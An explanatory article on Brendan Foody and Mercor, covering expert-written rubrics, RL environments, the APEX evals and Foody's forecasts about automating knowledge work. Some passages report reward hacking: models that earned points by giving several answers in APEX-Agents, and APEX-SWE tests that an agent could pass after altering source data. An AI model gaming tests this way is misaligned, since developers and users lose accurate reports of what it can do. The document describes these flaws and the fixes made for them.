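# Brendan Foody's public views on AI and the automation of knowledge work

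## Brendan Foody, Mercor and how experts train AI models

Brendan Foody is the co-founder and chief executive of Mercor, a San Francisco company that pays professionals such as doctors, lawyers and bankers to produce the tests and training data that AI models learn from. He started the company in 2023, at 19, with Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, two friends from his high school debate team, and then dropped out of Georgetown University. Mercor at first matched overseas software engineers with companies that wanted to hire them. Foody remained chief executive when it began supplying experts to AI laboratories.

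Since 2025, Foody has described in posts, talks and interviews how he expects AI to affect knowledge work, which is paid work done mainly by thinking, writing and analysing. He holds that expert human judgment limits AI progress, that AI will automate most but not all knowledge work, and that professionals will increasingly earn their living by training AI agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as files, email and a browser.

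### From recruiting to training data

The idea for Mercor came out of a hackathon in São Paulo. *Meet the world's youngest self-made billionaire* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that the first client paid $500 a week for a developer, and that Mercor gave the developer about 70 percent and kept the rest. The founders first matched candidates by hand, using WhatsApp and Google Sheets. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, when that stopped scaling in mid-2023, they built an AI interviewer that questions each candidate by video for 20 minutes.

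In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other laboratories wanted specialists to judge and correct their models' work, and Mercor began to supply them from its pool of vetted people. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Mercor's rival Scale AI, a large seller of training data, and OpenAI and Google, which compete with Meta, then stopped working with Scale. Contrary Research names Mercor among the firms that picked up the business. Scale sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former Scale employee had downloaded confidential customer documents before joining Mercor.

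To get work, experts must now pass the AI interview, an identity check and a background check, and sign away the intellectual property in what they produce. Mercor pays them by the hour and bills the client at a higher rate. Its clients are still mostly the AI laboratories, but it now also builds tests for businesses that want to know whether an agent can do a particular job to their standard.

Lazarus (2026) reported in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that hackers took an estimated four terabytes of Mercor's data in March 2026, including contractors' Social Security numbers and internal records of how Anthropic and Meta prepare their training. Foody told Lazarus that every frontier laboratory had expanded its business with Mercor since the theft.

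### How large Mercor is

On 10 November 2026, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. Riley (2026) points out in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that part of the money bought shares from employees rather than going into the business, and that the company has not disclosed how much.

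Sales have grown faster than the valuation. Foody wrote on X that gross sales for the latest month had reached $250 million, or $3 billion at an annual rate, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026). In June the annual rate had just passed $2 billion. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that 60 to 70 percent of gross revenue goes to the contractors. If that still holds, Mercor keeps about $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion a year for its own costs and profit.

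The size of the workforce is less clear. Foody's November post describes more than five million experts in the network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". This cannot be literally true, and the five million are better understood as people Mercor could call on. *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026), a May post on Mercor's engineering blog, reports just over 30,000 contractors active in a given week, about 0.6 percent of five million. Even if that number has doubled since, it would be near one percent.

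According to the same post, weekly payouts were over $14 million. Divided among 30,000 people, that is about $470 each, or a little over five hours' work at $90 an hour. For the average active contractor, this was a side income in the spring of 2026, although a minority may have worked full time.

In late November 2026 Mercor said that its average contracted rate was $90 an hour, up from $85 in October 2025, and that it paid out more than $4 million a day. The payout figure is probably low, because Mercor was already reporting $4 million a day in July, when sales were about a third smaller. Sacra's percentages would imply closer to $5 million or $6 million a day now.

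### Foody's financial interest

Forbes estimates that each of Mercor's three founders owns 21 percent of the company, a stake worth $4.2 billion at the November valuation. This wealth is on paper because Mercor is private, and the company declined to comment on the estimate, according to Ramesh (2026), in *Indian American Mercor founders see fortunes double to $4.2 billion*. By that estimate, a 10 percent change in Mercor's valuation would change Foody's fortune by about $420 million.

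His claims bear directly on that valuation. Laboratories have a reason to buy more expert judgment from Mercor if they believe a lack of it is holding their models back, and professionals have a reason to sign up if they believe that training agents is the work of the future. Foody also invested his own money in Deeptune, a startup that builds simulated office software for agents to practise on, a few months before Mercor bought it in July 2026. He told Lazarus that a possible acquisition was his main reason for investing.

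None of this makes him wrong, and he sees what the laboratories order and what they pay for it, which few outsiders do. But his commercial interest is a good reason to check his figures and forecasts against independent evidence, as the example of the five million experts shows.

### How experts train a model

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves and performs tasks. Mercor's experts mostly work at this stage.

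The simplest kind of post-training is imitation, which developers call supervised fine-tuning. For example, a lawyer writes a complete, good answer to a request, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. Every example takes an expert's time, and the model is trained only on what the expert thought to write down.

In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training strengthens the behaviour behind the high scores. Nobody has to write the ideal answer, but somebody has to supply the scores. How hard that is depends on the task, and Foody (2025) describes the range in *Welcome to The Era of Evals*. A computer can check the result in chess, mathematics and much programming. It cannot do so for an investment memo, a legal brief or a therapy session, and experts may defend several different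 answers. Everyday computer tasks such as planning a trip fall in between, because the goal is vague at first but a program can check the outcome once someone has defined the goal.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or training on human preferences, is one way to score work that a computer cannot check. Experts rank several answers to the same request. Contrary Research gives the example of physicians who compare a model's competing diagnoses. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the experts' rankings, and it can score far more answers than the experts could read. The method's weakness is that a ranking records which answer the expert preferred but not why.

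A rubric is a list of criteria with points, which an expert writes to score work that has no single right answer. Another AI model usually marks each attempt against the list, so one rubric can score thousands of attempts. An answer can also earn partial credit, and an engineer can look up why it lost points.

An eval is a test of what a model can do, made of tasks and a way to score the answers. Mercor publishes a family of evals called APEX, the AI Productivity Index, which it builds from the tasks of working professionals. The first version, in October 2025, had 200 tasks from investment banking, consulting, law and medicine. Each would take a professional one to eight hours. About 100 experts worked on it, and their scoring rubrics averaged 29 criteria per task.

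The same tasks and rubrics can be used to train a model or to test it, but not both, because a model trained on the test tasks will score well on them whether or not it has learned anything general. Test builders therefore hold some tasks back, and Mercor enlarged its held-back set for APEX to 400 tasks in December 2025.

An RL environment is a simulated workplace with files, applications, tasks and scoring, in which an agent can practise. Lazarus compares Deeptune's version to a flight simulator. Foody divides an environment into worlds, apps and tasks in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk that uses a legal environment as its example. Contrary Research explains that, to train a customer service agent, builders might create a help-desk system with realistic tickets, customer histories, a knowledge base and rules for escalating cases. The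 agent can fail repeatedly without affecting real customers, and a grading program scores how accurately and quickly it resolves each ticket and whether it follows company policy.

Expert data is the general term for what the professionals produce: rubrics, example answers, corrections and environments.

### An invented example: a lawyer's rubric

In an invented case, much simpler than a real one, a company asks whether it may end a supply contract early. A lawyer writes a rubric that gives 5 points for citing the governing clause, 3 for flagging the notice deadline and 2 for inventing no facts. The model then makes four attempts.

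| Attempt | Cites the clause (5) | Flags the deadline (3) | Invents no facts (2) | Score | Difference from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | +4 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 | +1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −4 |

The mean score is (10 + 7 + 5 + 2) / 4 = 6. Training makes the model more likely to use the reasoning and wording of A and B, and less likely to use those of C and D. In the simplest version of the method, the size of each adjustment is proportional to the score's difference from the mean, so A counts four times as much as B.

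The cycle then repeats, and the mean rises as the model improves. Training reinforces attempt B here, but would discourage the same answer once the mean had passed 7. If all four attempts earned the same score, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task. Experts therefore have to set tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

They also have to assign the right number of points to each criterion. Under this rubric, an attempt that cited the clause and flagged the deadline but made up a fact would score 8. With a mean score of 6, training would reinforce the whole attempt, including the made-up fact, even though a client who relied on that fact could be in serious trouble. One remedy is a hurdle, a criterion that an answer must meet before it can earn any other points. Mercor uses hurdles in its AI Consumer Index, an eval of everyday tasks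 such as shopping, which also penalises claims that the model's web sources do not support. Contrary Research describes both rules as guards against reward hacking, in which a model collects points without doing what the user wanted.

Real legal evals are far bigger than this. The one Mercor lists with its partner Harvey has 1,749 tasks across 24 practice areas and grades finished products such as memos and marked-up contracts.

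### Foody's main statements

- April 2025: an interview on No Priors, a podcast about AI, on Mercor and the future of work.
- 30 June 2025: the post *Welcome to The Era of Evals*, on evals and reinforcement learning.
- September 2025: the post "The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine", on RL environments and the economy.
- 16 October 2025: an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, on expert training data, hiring and Foody's own career. Conversations with Tyler released it on 7 January 2026.
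- June 2026: an interview on 20VC, a podcast about venture capital, on Mercor and its market.
- 2026, no later than August: the talk at Sequoia Capital's Own Your Intelligence event, on how developers build RL environments.
- 10 November 2026: Foody's post on the $750 million funding round, about Mercor's plans for business customers.

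## Is expert judgment what limits AI progress?

Foody's answer is yes. He has made the argument in pieces since June 2025, and it has four premises:

1. Reinforcement learning works so well that a model can master any eval a developer builds.
2. Existing evals miss most of the work that people do for pay.
3. Professionals have never written down much of what they know, so models cannot learn it from text.
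4. In most fields a model cannot reliably find its own mistakes, so a person has to.

If all four hold, what the laboratories mainly lack is good evals, and therefore experts who can say what good work is.

### The four premises

Programming is the best example of the first two. In *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, Foody (2026) points to SWE-bench, an eval that uses real problem reports from open-source software. Once laboratories could measure coding agents this way, they could improve them step by step. The best model now solves 98.2 percent of the checked version, according to Mercor's November 2026 leaderboards, *APEX Benchmarks*. Programmers had already published the code and automatic tests that made such an eval possible, but Foody argues that law, medicine, finance and consulting have no equivalent.

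However, a model that masters an eval may not have mastered the job. When Mercor wrote 50 new tasks in the style of SWE-bench, Claude Fable 5 scored 78.7 percent on them, compared with 95.9 percent on the public ones. Mercor's tasks may have been harder, or the model may have overfit to the public ones. The first premise is therefore safest as a weaker claim, that training reliably raises a model's score on a given test but may improve its ability at the underlying work by less.

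Foody illustrates the third premise with law. He told the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that the right approach to many legal problems exists only in experts' heads, so a model can learn it only if someone puts it into the training data. In his November 2026 post, Foody adds that an agent needs to know how a particular company does the task, with its own systems, policies and standards.

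The fourth premise matters most, because without it models could write the missing evals themselves. At Sequoia Capital, Foody said that if Claude Fable had to write criteria for its own mistakes, it "might get half of them right and half wrong". Every attempt is graded against the same rubric, so training would reinforce the same errors each time instead of averaging them out.

The argument also depends on how far training on one task improves performance on others. If it helps only with nearly identical tasks, labs need evals for almost everything, and expert judgment severely limits progress. A modest number of expert tasks could be enough if the gains extend to many different tasks.

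### A legal environment and its results

For an environment shown in the Sequoia talk, lawyers from firms such as Latham & Watkins wrote a scenario based on one of their real projects. They then outlined its data room, the collection of documents a legal team works from, including messages, emails and file sizes. AI models helped fill in the documents, which form the environment's world. The environment's apps are working copies of Google's office software.

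In one task, the agent has to compare the maximum total liability of two companies in the scenario, Sterling Oil Tankers International and Cooper Jefferies Energy, under a petroleum law. The answer depends on facts scattered through the data room. Experts write the rubric and have to account for several good approaches and dozens of possible mistakes. To check the rubric, Mercor runs the model ten times and uses software and human reviewers to see whether the scores match what the experts intended.

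Mercor trained GLM 4.7, a model that anyone can download and retrain, on 1,800 such tasks with about $500,000 of computing. Its score in corporate law rose from 4.7 to 26.6 percent, roughly level with the 25.9 percent that *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reported for the best of eight models in January 2026. Foody said the gains also carried over to the first APEX, which has no data rooms, and to GDPval, an OpenAI eval of tasks from 44 occupations.

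Foody mentioned $2,000 as a price for one legal task. At that price, 1,800 tasks would cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the computing, so the experts' work was probably the main expense in this run. The result is good evidence that expert tasks improve a model, but weaker evidence that experts are the bottleneck, because Foody didn't describe any comparison with cheaper tasks written by a model. The gains also transferred to other evals, which makes each task more valuable but reduces the number of tasks a laboratory needs.

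The underlying model also limits progress. It learns little from a task it always fails, so experts cannot teach it work that is far beyond its ability. Foody told the audience that the ideal task is one the model solves once or twice in 16 attempts.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. He also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims make it harder to treat expert judgment as the one thing holding models back. They do not refute Foody, because Kaplan does not isolate expert data, which may account for some of the algorithmic progress. Foody offered spending as evidence, writing in March 2026 that many laboratories were raising their budgets for environments tenfold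 and already spending over $1 billion each. That spending shows they value expert data, but not that they lack it more than they lack chips or researchers.

### The project with 100 experts

*The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine* (Foody, 2025) describes the project that is Foody's main evidence that the need for experts keeps returning. A team of 100 people looked for mistakes that a leading agent made while using a tool, and wrote rubrics to score them. At first everyone could stump the agent easily, but six months later only 20 people could. Mercor then gave the agent more tools and set tasks that would take a person over ten hours, and all 100 could contribute again.

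Foody concludes that laboratories will need people as long as people can do tasks that agents cannot. This is reasonable, but his account supports the sceptics nearly as well. Within six months, four in five experts could no longer find a mistake, and Mercor made them useful again only by making the work harder. Mercor can keep doing this only while there are harder tasks that people can still do and judge. Foody does not name the client or the model, so outsiders cannot check the figures.

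Each extension also costs more. Foody calculated at Sequoia that a ten-hour task at $150 an hour costs $1,500 in expert time. He expects the next tasks to take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours, which at the same rate would cost $15,000 or $150,000 each. Laboratories might pay that for a few tasks, but probably not for the 50,000 a month that Foody says some laboratories might buy now.

### What the APEX scores show

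*The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes the extended version of the first APEX, which has 100 cases for each of the original four professions. The model gets a request and source documents and answers in a single turn. The score is the share of rubric criteria that the answer meets, with about 15 criteria per case. In one banking case, the model has to calculate investors' annual return from a company sale to within 0.3 percentage points of 29.79 percent. GPT-5 came first with 67.0 percent. On Mercor's current single-turn test, APEX-1, Gemini 4 Argon leads with 81.1 percent.

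APEX-Agents is closer to office work. Teams of professionals spent five to ten days acting out each of 33 projects, producing an average of 166 files per project. The first APEX gives credit for partly correct answers, but an agent passes an APEX-Agents task only if it meets every criterion. Experts estimated that the 480 tasks would take a professional 1.8 hours on average. Their estimates were somewhat high for the 96 tasks that colleagues actually did, which took an average of 1.4 hours rather than the estimated 1.7.

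| Date in 2026 | Version | Leading model | Tasks passed at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Original, 480 tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% |
| June | Original, 480 tasks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6% |
| September | 1.1, 240 tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% |
| November | 1.1, 240 tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% |

The June score comes from Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). It may be too high, because in early July Mercor discovered that models were gaining points by giving several answers where only one was right. The rubrics gave credit whenever the correct answer appeared, even if the model had not committed to it. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that Mercor withdrew the affected scores, clarified the tasks and introduced a stricter grader. Clearer tasks raised scores overall, so 84.2 percent is not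 comparable with January's 24.0 percent. Within the new version, the leader's failure rate fell from 31.4 to 15.8 percent in eleven weeks.

This is what the first premise predicts. The pace suggests that APEX-Agents will soon be too easy to be useful. Other legal work remains much harder. Gemini 4 Argon passes 82.4 percent of APEX-Agents but scores only 27.4 percent on the legal eval that Mercor runs with Harvey. That eval grades finished memos and marked-up contracts, while 422 of the 480 tasks in the original APEX-Agents asked only for a message.

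Reliability lags as well. In September the most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 56.3 percent of tasks on all four attempts. A law firm that wants to stop checking an agent's work would care more about this figure than about the headline score.

### How much work the evals cover

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives figures for the second premise. Mercor took 29 evals and matched their tasks to the US Labor Department's list of 923 occupations and 18,797 work tasks. It counted a work task as covered if at least five eval questions matched it. By that standard, the evals cover 924 work tasks, about 5 percent, and reach 208 occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

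The true gap is probably smaller. Mercor itself warns that an incomplete list of evals makes coverage look too low. It also left out evals that models have already mastered, so some work may count as uncovered because models are good at it. The list of occupations includes physical jobs, which are not Foody's subject. Most importantly, the map shows where nobody has measured AI, which is not necessarily where AI fails.

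Mercor has a commercial interest in its evals' results because it sells data to address the weaknesses they reveal. Low scores suggest that models need this data, and rising scores suggest that it works. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* offers customers more than 50,000 ready-made tasks from the same network of experts that builds the benchmark. Higher scores may therefore partly reflect practice on similar tasks.

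Outsiders can check the published tasks. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) audited all 25 public integration tasks in APEX-SWE, Mercor's software eval. In 13 of them, an agent could alter the source data and still pass every test. One task requires a script that uploads a list of users. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the original list.

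The APEX scores are therefore useful for comparing models and tracking their progress on these tasks, but they are a poor guide to how much of a banker's or lawyer's job an agent could take over.

### How much Foody expects AI to automate

In October 2025 Foody told Cowen that models were quickly becoming able to automate 50 to 75 percent of what experts do, but would struggle with the last 25 percent for a very long time. A month later he told Roytburg that AI would automate "maybe two-thirds of knowledge work". In March 2026 he wrote that "for decades to come" people would still solve some tasks that models fail.

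He has not explained how he arrived at these shares, or whether they refer to tasks, hours or wages, so they are best read as rough guesses. He gives more detail on why the rest should be hard to automate. He says that much expertise is unwritten, there are many rare cases, the same job differs between companies, and work involves other people. When Foody asks professionals what share of their tasks requires interacting with others, most say 60 or 70 percent, but he estimates that about 1 percent of evals measure this.

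These reasons are in tension with his first premise. If models can master anything that an expert can turn into an eval, they will be unable to do the last quarter only until experts write evals for it. Models may remain unable to do it for decades if experts cannot write those evals, but then Mercor's rubrics will not help much either. Foody's best answer is that experts will keep having new evals to write, because companies change their methods and agents take on longer work. That would give experts lasting work, but it does not support a fixed share of 25 percent.

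### His forecasts from October 2025

Foody said he would be shocked if, within six to twelve months, models were not enormously capable at tasks that require many tools and take a person 50 or 100 hours. The twelve months ended in October 2026.

He was mostly right about tools, as the APEX-Agents scores suggest, but too optimistic about task length. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon: how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the horizon would reach 50 hours around the end of February 2027 and 100 hours in June. These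 are largely software tasks with checkable answers, and a 50% success rate is low for an agent that works alone.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It measures how often agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent managed 2.5 percent in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been very fast, but the best model still falls short on more than half of the projects.

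Two other forecasts are harder to judge. Foody guessed that in two or three years the legal scholar Cass Sunstein might need a week of probing to catch a model in an error. Cowen guessed six months. Both expected a model to match Pablo Neruda's median poem within a year and to take much longer to match his best, though whether a model has matched them depends on who judges the poems.

### Can a rubric capture taste?

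Cowen raised this problem with Foody. He paraphrased Immanuel Kant as holding, in the *Critique of Judgment*, that taste is what no rubric can capture. If taste is the most valuable thing experts have, Mercor may be paying them for the wrong thing when it mainly asks for rubrics.

Foody replied that experts can rank answers instead, as in RLHF, until the model learns their preferences. This reply has merit because people can often recognise better work without being able to say why it is better, and ranking keeps the expert in the process. But a ranking doesn't record the expert's reasons.

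Neither method settles whose taste should count. Cowen mentioned studies in which readers preferred AI poems to human ones, although people with more developed taste thought the AI poems were worse. Foody said that the laboratories decide, and that they generally aim to please their most active users. A laboratory may therefore pay a poet to train a model but overrule the poet's judgment in favor of what those users prefer.

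### Could models learn without expert tests?

Foody accepts that AI models can sometimes learn without human experts. His examples are mathematics, some programming and cyber defence, where one agent can attack while another defends. A weaker model can also learn from tasks that a stronger one writes. In June 2025 he predicted that AI would eventually learn from real-world results, such as pupils' test scores or completed sales, though he thought people would still have to guide the steps in between.

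In mathematics, automatic checks can replace expert grading. Anthropic reports that its new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can verify every step. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that AI progress may have sped up less on tasks whose correctness is hard to verify than in programming and mathematics.

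Models have already taken over much of the grading. Mercor's AI grader for the original APEX-Agents agreed with experts on 98.5 percent of 747 judgments about whether an answer met a criterion. That leaves experts to write the criteria, and Foody says an AI assistant makes them much more efficient at it. The expert time needed per rubric may therefore fall a long way before models can do without experts.

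For now, independent evidence supports Foody's view of test-writing. METR asked models to design new evals, and its staff judged none of the evals useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But designing an eval for METR's researchers is harder than writing a rubric for a slide deck, so models may be able to write such rubrics sooner.

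### Would superintelligence make human data needless?

Some AI researchers expect superintelligence, AI that exceeds people at every task, and ask why anyone would then need human data. Foody replies by citing the project with 100 experts, in which the experts were needed again for harder tasks whenever the agent caught up. This doesn't answer the researchers' question, because if AI exceeded people at every task, experts would have no harder tasks to set. The disagreement is therefore about when, or whether, AI will reach that point.

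The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026). Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

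This is evidence against the broadest form of Foody's claim, since a severe shortage of expert judgment should have shown up as a bottleneck. It is not decisive, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and because expert judgment matters least on well-specified tasks. A model could improve very quickly on such tasks and still write poor legal memos.

The forecast of superhuman AI before 2028 could easily be wrong, but Foody has given little reason to expect it to take decades. In his one detailed case, most of the experts could no longer find mistakes within about six months.

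## Will most professionals end up training AI agents?

In October 2025, Foody said on Conversations with Tyler that he would not be surprised if most high-end knowledge workers were training models within five years (by October 2030), either in their full-time jobs or through Mercor.

Foody did not define "high-end" or say how much of a person's time has to go into training agents. His examples suggest he means most of it, since he expects investment bankers to build RL environments instead of doing the analysis, and consultants, software engineers and customer support staff to do the same in their fields. On a looser reading, the prediction would also cover a lawyer who sometimes corrects an agent's draft and saves the correction, and it could come true without changing how anyone earns a living.

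Foody thinks professionals need almost no technical skill for this work, as long as they know their field and can find the agent's mistakes. This is plausible, since Mercor's contractors already do it. It is less clear whether there will be enough of this work for most professionals.

### Teaching a task once

Foody's reasoning starts from the difference between variable and fixed costs. Filing a tax return is a variable cost because people pay it for every return. Foody argues that teaching a model to file taxes is a fixed cost, which society pays once however many returns the model files. He explains why Mercor pays poets $150 an hour in the same way, saying that what they teach a model can reach billions of users.

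Suppose a company's analysts do a 10-hour task 1,000 times a year. That takes 10,000 hours, or five full-time jobs of 2,000 hours each. Teaching an agent to do the task takes 200 hours, so the company saves 9,800 hours in the first year. But the teaching gives one person only five weeks' work. To keep all five analysts busy as teachers, the company would need 50 such tasks to teach every year (10,000 / 200).

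It would not help if colleagues already did those 50 tasks. Fifty tasks of this size take 500,000 hours a year, or 250 jobs, and teaching them all to an agent would employ only five people for a year. The tasks would have to be new work, or work that the agent must keep relearning.

Teaching an agent takes up a larger share of the hours when a task repeats less often. If a task repeats 20 times, teaching it takes as long as doing it by hand, so the company has little reason to teach it. Companies will mostly pay for teaching when it takes fewer hours than the work it replaces. Training can therefore employ as many people as before only if total work grows.

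### Will there be enough left to teach?

Foody expects new tools and longer tasks to keep giving experts something to teach, as they did in his project with 100 experts. He also argues that every company has its own way of working, which its agents will have to learn.

The last point is probably his best. Suppose 20 companies share the 1,000 repetitions equally, and each has to teach an agent its own method. Teaching then takes 4,000 hours (20 × 200), or 40 percent of the original work. If the methods changed completely every six months, teaching would take 8,000 hours a year.

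However, this assumes that each company's agent is trained from scratch. An agent already trained on the general task might need only 20 more hours to learn one company's exceptions. Training an agent on the general task for 200 hours and then adapting it to 20 companies would take 600 hours, or 6 percent of the original work.

Foody's answer is enough only if three conditions hold. New things to teach must appear about as fast as agents master the old ones, learning one task must not make the next much quicker to teach, and people must keep doing most of the teaching themselves. Mercor's legal training run counts against the second condition, because its gains carried over to other evals. The third is already becoming less true as AI assistants help experts write rubrics.

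### Elastic demand

If cheaper work leads customers to buy much more of it, people may keep their jobs even though each task takes them less time. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by one percent. Foody told Cowen that this elasticity is the right thing to look at when asking which jobs AI will displace. In his example, software engineers become 10 times as productive, the world buys 100 times as much software, and there are 10 times as many engineers.

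Suppose productivity rises by a factor of A and the price falls to 1/A of what it was. If the elasticity of demand is e, customers buy A^e times as much. Each worker produces A times as much, so the labour needed is multiplied by A^e / A, which is A^(e−1). Foody's example implies e = 2.

| Elasticity (e) | Output when A = 10 | Labour when A = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
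| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 2 | 100 times as much | 10 times as much |

Foody considers demand elastic for software, building businesses, investing (though less so than software) and deciding how companies use their resources. He suggests it may be inelastic for accounting and customer support, because the world may need only so much of either. When Cowen proposed education as another inelastic field, Foody agreed, but he expects teachers to remain important and teach smaller classes. He gave no measured elasticity for any of these fields.

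The early evidence is mixed. *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now* (Ip, 2026) reports that the number of software developers was up 5 percent in January, which fits Foody's view of software. But *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (Axios, 2026) reports that output in the main white-collar sectors has grown for three years while employment has fallen 1.9 percent from its November 2022 peak. An elasticity between 0 and 1 would produce this pattern, as would companies keeping the gains as profit instead of cutting prices.

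The formula also treats all workers as interchangeable. Foody classes customer support as an inelastic field, but SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy research institute, reports that employment in customer support has fallen among young workers while holding steady or growing among older ones.

More seriously, the formula works only while each unit of output still needs some human time. If agents do 90 percent of the work on each program, engineers become 10 times as productive, and with e = 2 the formula predicts 10 times as many of them. At 99 percent it predicts 100 times as many, and at 100 percent infinitely many, even though no program would then need an engineer. The only human work left would be teaching the agents, and the hours that takes do not rise with the number of programs sold.

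Foody's two arguments are therefore in tension. In the fixed-cost argument, agents repeat a task without people, whereas in the elasticity argument, rising demand creates jobs because people still help produce every unit. Both can be true of different parts of a job. Agents might take over two-thirds of it while demand for the remaining third grows. Elastic demand could then save professionals' jobs, but most would spend their time doing the remaining third rather than training agents, as Foody predicts.

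### The comparison with the industrial revolution

Foody told Roytburg that 75 percent of Americans once worked as farmers and about 1 percent do now, which freed people to do everything else. He accepts that AI will cause short-term job losses, but he calls it a "Luddite mindset" to see productivity gains as bad because of them. In his September 2025 post, he compares people who train AI to the workers who designed the first industrial machines and kept them running.

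History supports the general point that new kinds of work appear. The economist David Autor and colleagues found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Ip describes three ways technology has made up for the jobs it destroyed. It makes some of the remaining workers more productive and better paid, creates new businesses, and makes goods cheaper, leaving people more money to spend on other things.

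None of this requires the displaced workers to build or teach the machines. Most people who left farming did not make tractors, and they or their children found work in factories, shops, offices, schools and hospitals. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) similarly think the US economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, mostly in healthcare, construction and management. But they estimate that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

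The farming share also changed much more slowly, falling by about 74 percentage points over roughly two centuries, and was still around 40 percent in 1900. For Foody's prediction to come true, the share of high-end professionals who train models would have to rise by about 10 points a year, more than 25 times as fast.

"Short-term" losses can also last for most of a working life. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by about 46 percent, but real wages rose by only about 12 percent. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period "Engels' pause". *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) reports a possible early parallel in occupations that use AI heavily, where real wage growth declined by 6.7 percent after 2023 with no detectable effect on employment. The lowest earners lost the most, while top earners, the group closest to Foody's high-end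 professionals, showed no significant effect. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, whose affiliates manage funds that invested in Mercor's November round, though this finding does little to support Foody's case.

### Spending on AI, payroll and GDP

The summary of Foody's June 2026 interview with the podcast 20VC, *Mercor CEO on Why Application Layer Companies Have No Defensibility*, lists his arguments that "everyone is wrong" to expect AI to displace labour and that training agents will become a "massive labor category". The second claim is weaker than the one he made to Cowen, because millions of people could train agents without being a majority of any profession.

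He also forecast that spending on tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies charge by, will exceed spending on staff within five years. This could happen with or without AI displacing workers, since a company could reach that point by buying far more AI and keeping everyone, or by dismissing half its staff.

In his November 2026 post, Foody wrote that Mercor already spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employee salaries. He argued that if this ratio holds as AI spreads, it points towards double-digit GDP growth over the next five years, nearly three times the usual rate. He presumably means growth per year, since 10 percent over five years would be ordinary.

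But employee salaries leave out the contractors who do most of Mercor's human work. By Sacra's percentages, Mercor pays contractors about $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion a year. If it spent three times that on inference, the bill would be at least $5.4 billion, well above its gross sales of $3 billion. Mercor probably spends less on inference than on contractors, so its ratio of inference spending to employee salaries is a poor guide to other companies.

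The inference from AI spending to GDP growth is also weak. Spending on AI is a cost to the company, and growth depends on how much extra output the company gets in return. Foody says only that the spending pays for itself by making his team better at their jobs.

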